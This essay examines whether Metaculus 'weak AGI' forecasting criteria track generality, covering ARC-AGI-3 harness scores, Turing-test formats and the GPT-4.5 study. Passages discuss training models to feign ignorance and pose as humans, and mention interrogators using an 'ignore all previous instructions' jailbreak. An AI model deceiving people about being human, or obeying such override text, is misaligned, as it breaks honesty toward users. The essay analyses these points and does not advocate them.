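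Go-Explore is a clear example of a system that did well at a task without being general. Its best trained network scored over 18 million points and completed 1,441 levels of Montezuma's Revenge, although its training examples went no further than level three. This required little generalization, because every level after the third is nearly identical to it. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes a similar point about MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th.

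To answer the objection, a system would have to learn, from limited experience, tasks that its developers couldn't have prepared it for. The 100-hour rule helps by limiting experience, but developers know in advance which game the system will face.

ARC-AGI-3 removes that advantage. It consists of original games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, measures whether a player succeeds and how many actions it needs. The games are turn-based, so it makes no difference how long a model thinks between moves.

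ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores on its semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. They come from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games:

- With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize uses the same setup for every company's model. Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning setting.
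- With the provider adapter, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% at a slightly lower reasoning setting, and 98.6% at the maximum.

The difference at the maximum setting is about 36 percentage points for the same model on the same set of games, so it depends largely on what Astra can remember from move to move. The 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, should not be compared with other models' scores on the standard harness.

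The higher score is still good evidence against the objection about narrow optimization, because the adapter uses general features for managing long conversations and contains no solutions to particular games. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that.

Astra also learned efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among people who completed it. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Specialized Atari agents needed thousands of hours to learn one game, so Astra's result is much closer than theirs to what Chollet means by generality.

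Developers could still have trained Astra on the public ARC-AGI-3 games or on new games in the same style. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour test in Minecraft, a more open-ended game, but spent several hours growing potatoes after a monster blew it up.

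## Do the defenses and replacement questions tie resolution to generality?

Defenders of the weak question can admit that a developer could prepare a system for any one of its four tests. They reply that passing all four is much harder, but this argument fails if a developer trains for the whole list. They also reply that nobody can cram for a Turing test, but that depends on who the judges are.

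### Passing all four tests

If a system without generality has an even chance on each of the four tests, and the results are independent, it passes all four with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%. The reader in the earlier Bayes example starts at 50% and thinks a general system would have a 90% chance of passing. Seeing a system pass all four would raise this reader's confidence that it is general to about 94%.

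If a developer has trained the system for all four tests and it has a 0.9 chance of passing each, its chance of passing them all is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The same reader should then move only from 50% to 58%.

The test results are probably not independent, even without special training. Winogrande, the SAT and the Turing test all depend heavily on language, so a model that does well on one will probably do well on the others. If those three results always went together and only the game was independent, the chance of passing everything would be 1/4. The question also resolves on the first system to pass, so the chance of a pass rises with the number of systems that try. If ten non-general systems each had an independent 1/16 chance, at least one would pass 48% of the time.

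A longer list doesn't solve this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI, has a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, on whether AI will manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Both agree that eight would be strong evidence of generality. Their terms rule out using ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task. A system with an even chance on each task would reach eight about 5% of the time, rising to 93% if its chance on each were 0.9.

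The defense is strongest when some of the tests are hard to prepare for. Current models don't need preparation for the SAT, so the defense depends mostly on Montezuma's Revenge and the Turing test.

### Can a developer cram for a Turing test?

The weak question takes its Turing test from the Loebner Silver Prize. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* (2023), by a forum user called hold_my_fish, describes the contest's 2018 format. There were four judges and four rounds. In each round, a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one person by text message. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver, and none ever did.

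hold_my_fish thought this was the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. A reply to *Is weakly general AI already possible?* gave an example: GPT-4 was bad at most board games, and a judge could start one over text.

The best argument that the criterion measures generality is that a conversation has no fixed answers to leak and judges choose the tasks as they go. The test therefore works much like a held-out test of many abilities at once.

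But a developer can still prepare for what judges expect of a person. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze prize in 2018, pointed out that a program asked for the population of Norway seems more human if it has no idea. hold_my_fish expected that developers could teach a capable model this fairly easily, perhaps with instructions alone. Learning to hide knowledge makes a system better at the test without making it more general.

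Metaculus administrators noticed that judges in past contests had asked programs Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the criterion means "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". People with little or no knowledge of the field would not qualify as judges.

The prize's history doesn't clearly support that reading. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the organizers of the first contest recruited judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Even the pass mark is uncertain. The International Herald Tribune (2001) also gave it as half the judges, but a former judge put it at three out of four in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*.

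With only four judges, the difference between having to fool two and having to fool three is large. If the judges couldn't tell the program from the person and guessed, the program would fool at least two in 11 of 16 contests (69%), but at least three in only 5 of 16 (31%). If two were enough, a program with only a 30% chance of fooling each judge would still win about 35% of contests. A resolver should take the word "reliably" in the criterion seriously, because a program could win a single contest by luck.

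### Does GPT-4.5's result count?

The best-known evidence on this criterion comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants.

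Researchers told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators then picked it as the human, over the real person, 73% of the time. They picked it 36% of the time when it had only minimal instructions, and picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

Changing the prompt doubled the same model's win rate. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, since every program needs instructions and the model still had to seem more human than real people. Their defense is fair, but the instructions changed the model's manner without giving it new abilities. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

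The experiment almost certainly doesn't satisfy the question as the administrators read it. Jones and Bergen used lay interrogators and left tests with experts in AI or psychology for future work. The conversations were also short, with a median of eight messages. Commenters on *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a forum post about the study, made a similar complaint and preferred Metaculus's stricter version.

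Extra time alone may not help judges much. In a later round with a 15-minute limit, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. In the five-minute games, participants from the same recruitment site had picked Llama 65% of the time, but that difference could be chance. hold_my_fish wrote in 2023 that an unpracticed judge could typically spot a bot in two minutes, which is clearly no longer true.

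It is less clear whether expertise would help. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds, were better at detecting AI. In the newer experiment, self-reported knowledge made no consistent difference. But the most accurate interrogators were those who typed something strange or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators did either, but an informed judge would probably try both early. The 73% result shows that GPT-4.5 can pass a short test with lay judges, but not whether it could pass one with experts.

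### Are fixed criteria still useful as a proxy?

A more modest defense is that the criteria are only a proxy for general AI, but one that people can check. A trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* refused a bet that depended on the agreement of "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased, and asked for a definition instead. Another writer, who cited the strong question's forecast in a strategy document, agreed that it was a mediocre proxy but knew of nothing closer on a public prediction site, and mainly wanted to show how much expectations had changed.

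That use makes sense if the gap between the date a system meets the criteria and the date AGI arrives stays about the same, because the gap then cancels out when someone compares an old forecast with a new one. The gap probably hasn't stayed the same, though. Metaculus has loosened some of the criteria, and the weak question's median moved later during a period of rapid progress.

David Mathers, who has criticized the questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that everyone is forecasting the written criteria. Some people may be predicting their own idea of AGI, in which case the community median mixes forecasts of different events. Another user replied that forecasters on a site like Metaculus should be reading the criteria, and that going by feel would be a bad sign. But the organizers of a separate set of AI forecasts, which defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test, told participants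 to go by the spirit of the definition to avoid awkward edge cases.

Mathers also objected that all the tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to replace an office worker because it couldn't keep a project going for days or weeks. He added that the strong question doesn't test whether a system can learn new tasks as quickly as a person. The weak question's 100-hour limit tests learning, but only on one game.

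### Why resolution could come late

Conversely, a model could fail to meet the criteria however capable it becomes. Mathers repeated an example from the comments on one of the questions. If a judge asks how to make chemical weapons, a mainstream language model gives a stiff lecture about its principles, and the judge knows at once that it isn't a person.

A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* expected a delay of years for similar reasons. Someone has to bother to run the test, and the trader thought leading companies would prevent their models from appearing human. The trader probably overestimated the second problem, since GPT-4.5 posed as a person when Jones and Bergen told it to. A developer could presumably train a model to dodge a question about chemical weapons the way a person would. But to resolve a forecasting question, the company would then have to publicize a system it had built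 to deceive people.

The organizers discontinued the Loebner Prize after 2019, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) eventually resolved as "Ambiguous". The weak question avoids that outcome because a test of the same type would count, but somebody still has to organize one.

An unresolved question is therefore weak evidence that general AI doesn't exist. Suppose a reader gives even odds that a general system already exists. If one does, the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that someone would have run the tests and resolved the question by now. If none does, the reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a non-general system would have resolved it. Seeing the question still open should lower the reader's confidence only from 50% to about 42%. The rule that backdates resolution to the system's announcement corrects the record afterwards, but it doesn't help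 anyone using the question to tell whether AGI has arrived.

### Ethan Mollick's tally

On 14 February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, counted three of the weak question's four criteria as met, with only the Atari game left. The table compares his tally, as summarized in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), with the written criteria.

| Criterion | Model Mollick credited | Problem under the written criteria |
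|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | The judges were not experts |
| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | The threshold is 90% on a robust version, and even GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | OpenAI supplied images only for questions that needed them |
| Montezuma's Revenge | None | Not yet met |

He also credited three different models, which the unified-system clause rules out. So his tally is a reasonable summary of what AI could do, but it isn't close to a resolution. The table probably overstates the gap, since a single newer model could very likely have met the Winograd and SAT criteria.

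Forecasters were much more cautious than Mollick. The weak question's median at the time was still more than two years away, although he saw only one item left. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT45 AI News List* (2026), he also noted that forecasters expected "weak AGI" later than they had before ChatGPT came out. Other observers went further than he did. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an article from the same month, answered yes and cited the 73% result as evidence. Readers could reach opposite views of the same models depending on whether they followed only the forecast or only the commentary.

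### Do the replacements do better?

Barnett's replacement for his strong question drops the list of tests. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) requires at least two hours of conversation. The judges and the people the AI competes against must all be experts in current AI and how it fails, and they must all try to expose the AI. It passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of its human competitors, so with five competitors it only has to beat one.

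This fixes most of the weakness that the GPT-4.5 result revealed. There are no test items to leak, and experts can try many kinds of task in two hours. A developer could still train a model to imitate human mannerisms, but those alone are unlikely to satisfy such judges. The bigger risk is that the question resolves too late. One critic of adversarial Turing tests argued that people might still tell an AI from a human long after AI had transformed the economy. In October 2025 the estimate for Barnett's question was May 2029, about a year and a half later than the weak question's median at the time.

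Forecasters don't seem to regard the easier test as equivalent to AGI either. On a related Metaculus question, 41 forecasters gave a median estimate of 1.33 years between an AI passing the "silver" Turing test and someone developing an AGI system.

Metaculus raised the problem of narrow optimization when it asked forum readers to suggest ideas for an annual AGI benchmark. It proposed changing the tasks every year without telling developers what they would be. It also wanted to score how general each system is, instead of giving a yes or no, and to have forecasting questions that would last a year.

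Of the three replacements, this one deals most directly with contamination and narrow optimization. New tasks can't be in the training data, and developers can't train for tasks they can't predict. It would work less well if the tasks followed a pattern from year to year, because developers could then practice on earlier ones. Changing the tasks also makes scores from different years hard to compare, and a sliding score doesn't give a date for AGI unless someone picks a threshold. A commenter worried that a well-publicized benchmark might push companies to improve their systems faster, and at least three people connected with the research organization Rethink Priorities shared this concern. Metaculus called it valid and said it would consider the consequences before going ahead.

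The third replacement defines AGI by the work it can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

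A developer couldn't meet this definition by training a system for a few exams. A system trained to do nearly all the tasks in every office job would have very broad abilities, whatever the method. However, the definition doesn't directly test whether the system could learn a job that didn't exist during its training, and it leaves out physical work.

It is also much harder to check than an exam score. The institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that such a system exists, and the Manifold trader refused to bet on that kind of expert judgment. The cost limit and the requirement that the system be on sale could both delay a "yes" after a laboratory had built the system.

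The median expert put an 80% chance on the panel agreeing before 2100 and, if it does, expected agreement by 2050. The median date among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, was 2047. Both dates are decades later than the weak question's median of September 2027, but the definitions could account for most of the difference, since matching top professionals in every office job is far harder than passing four tests.

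Part of the difference may also be that the panel was cautious. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it began, the best model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, the testing organization METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.
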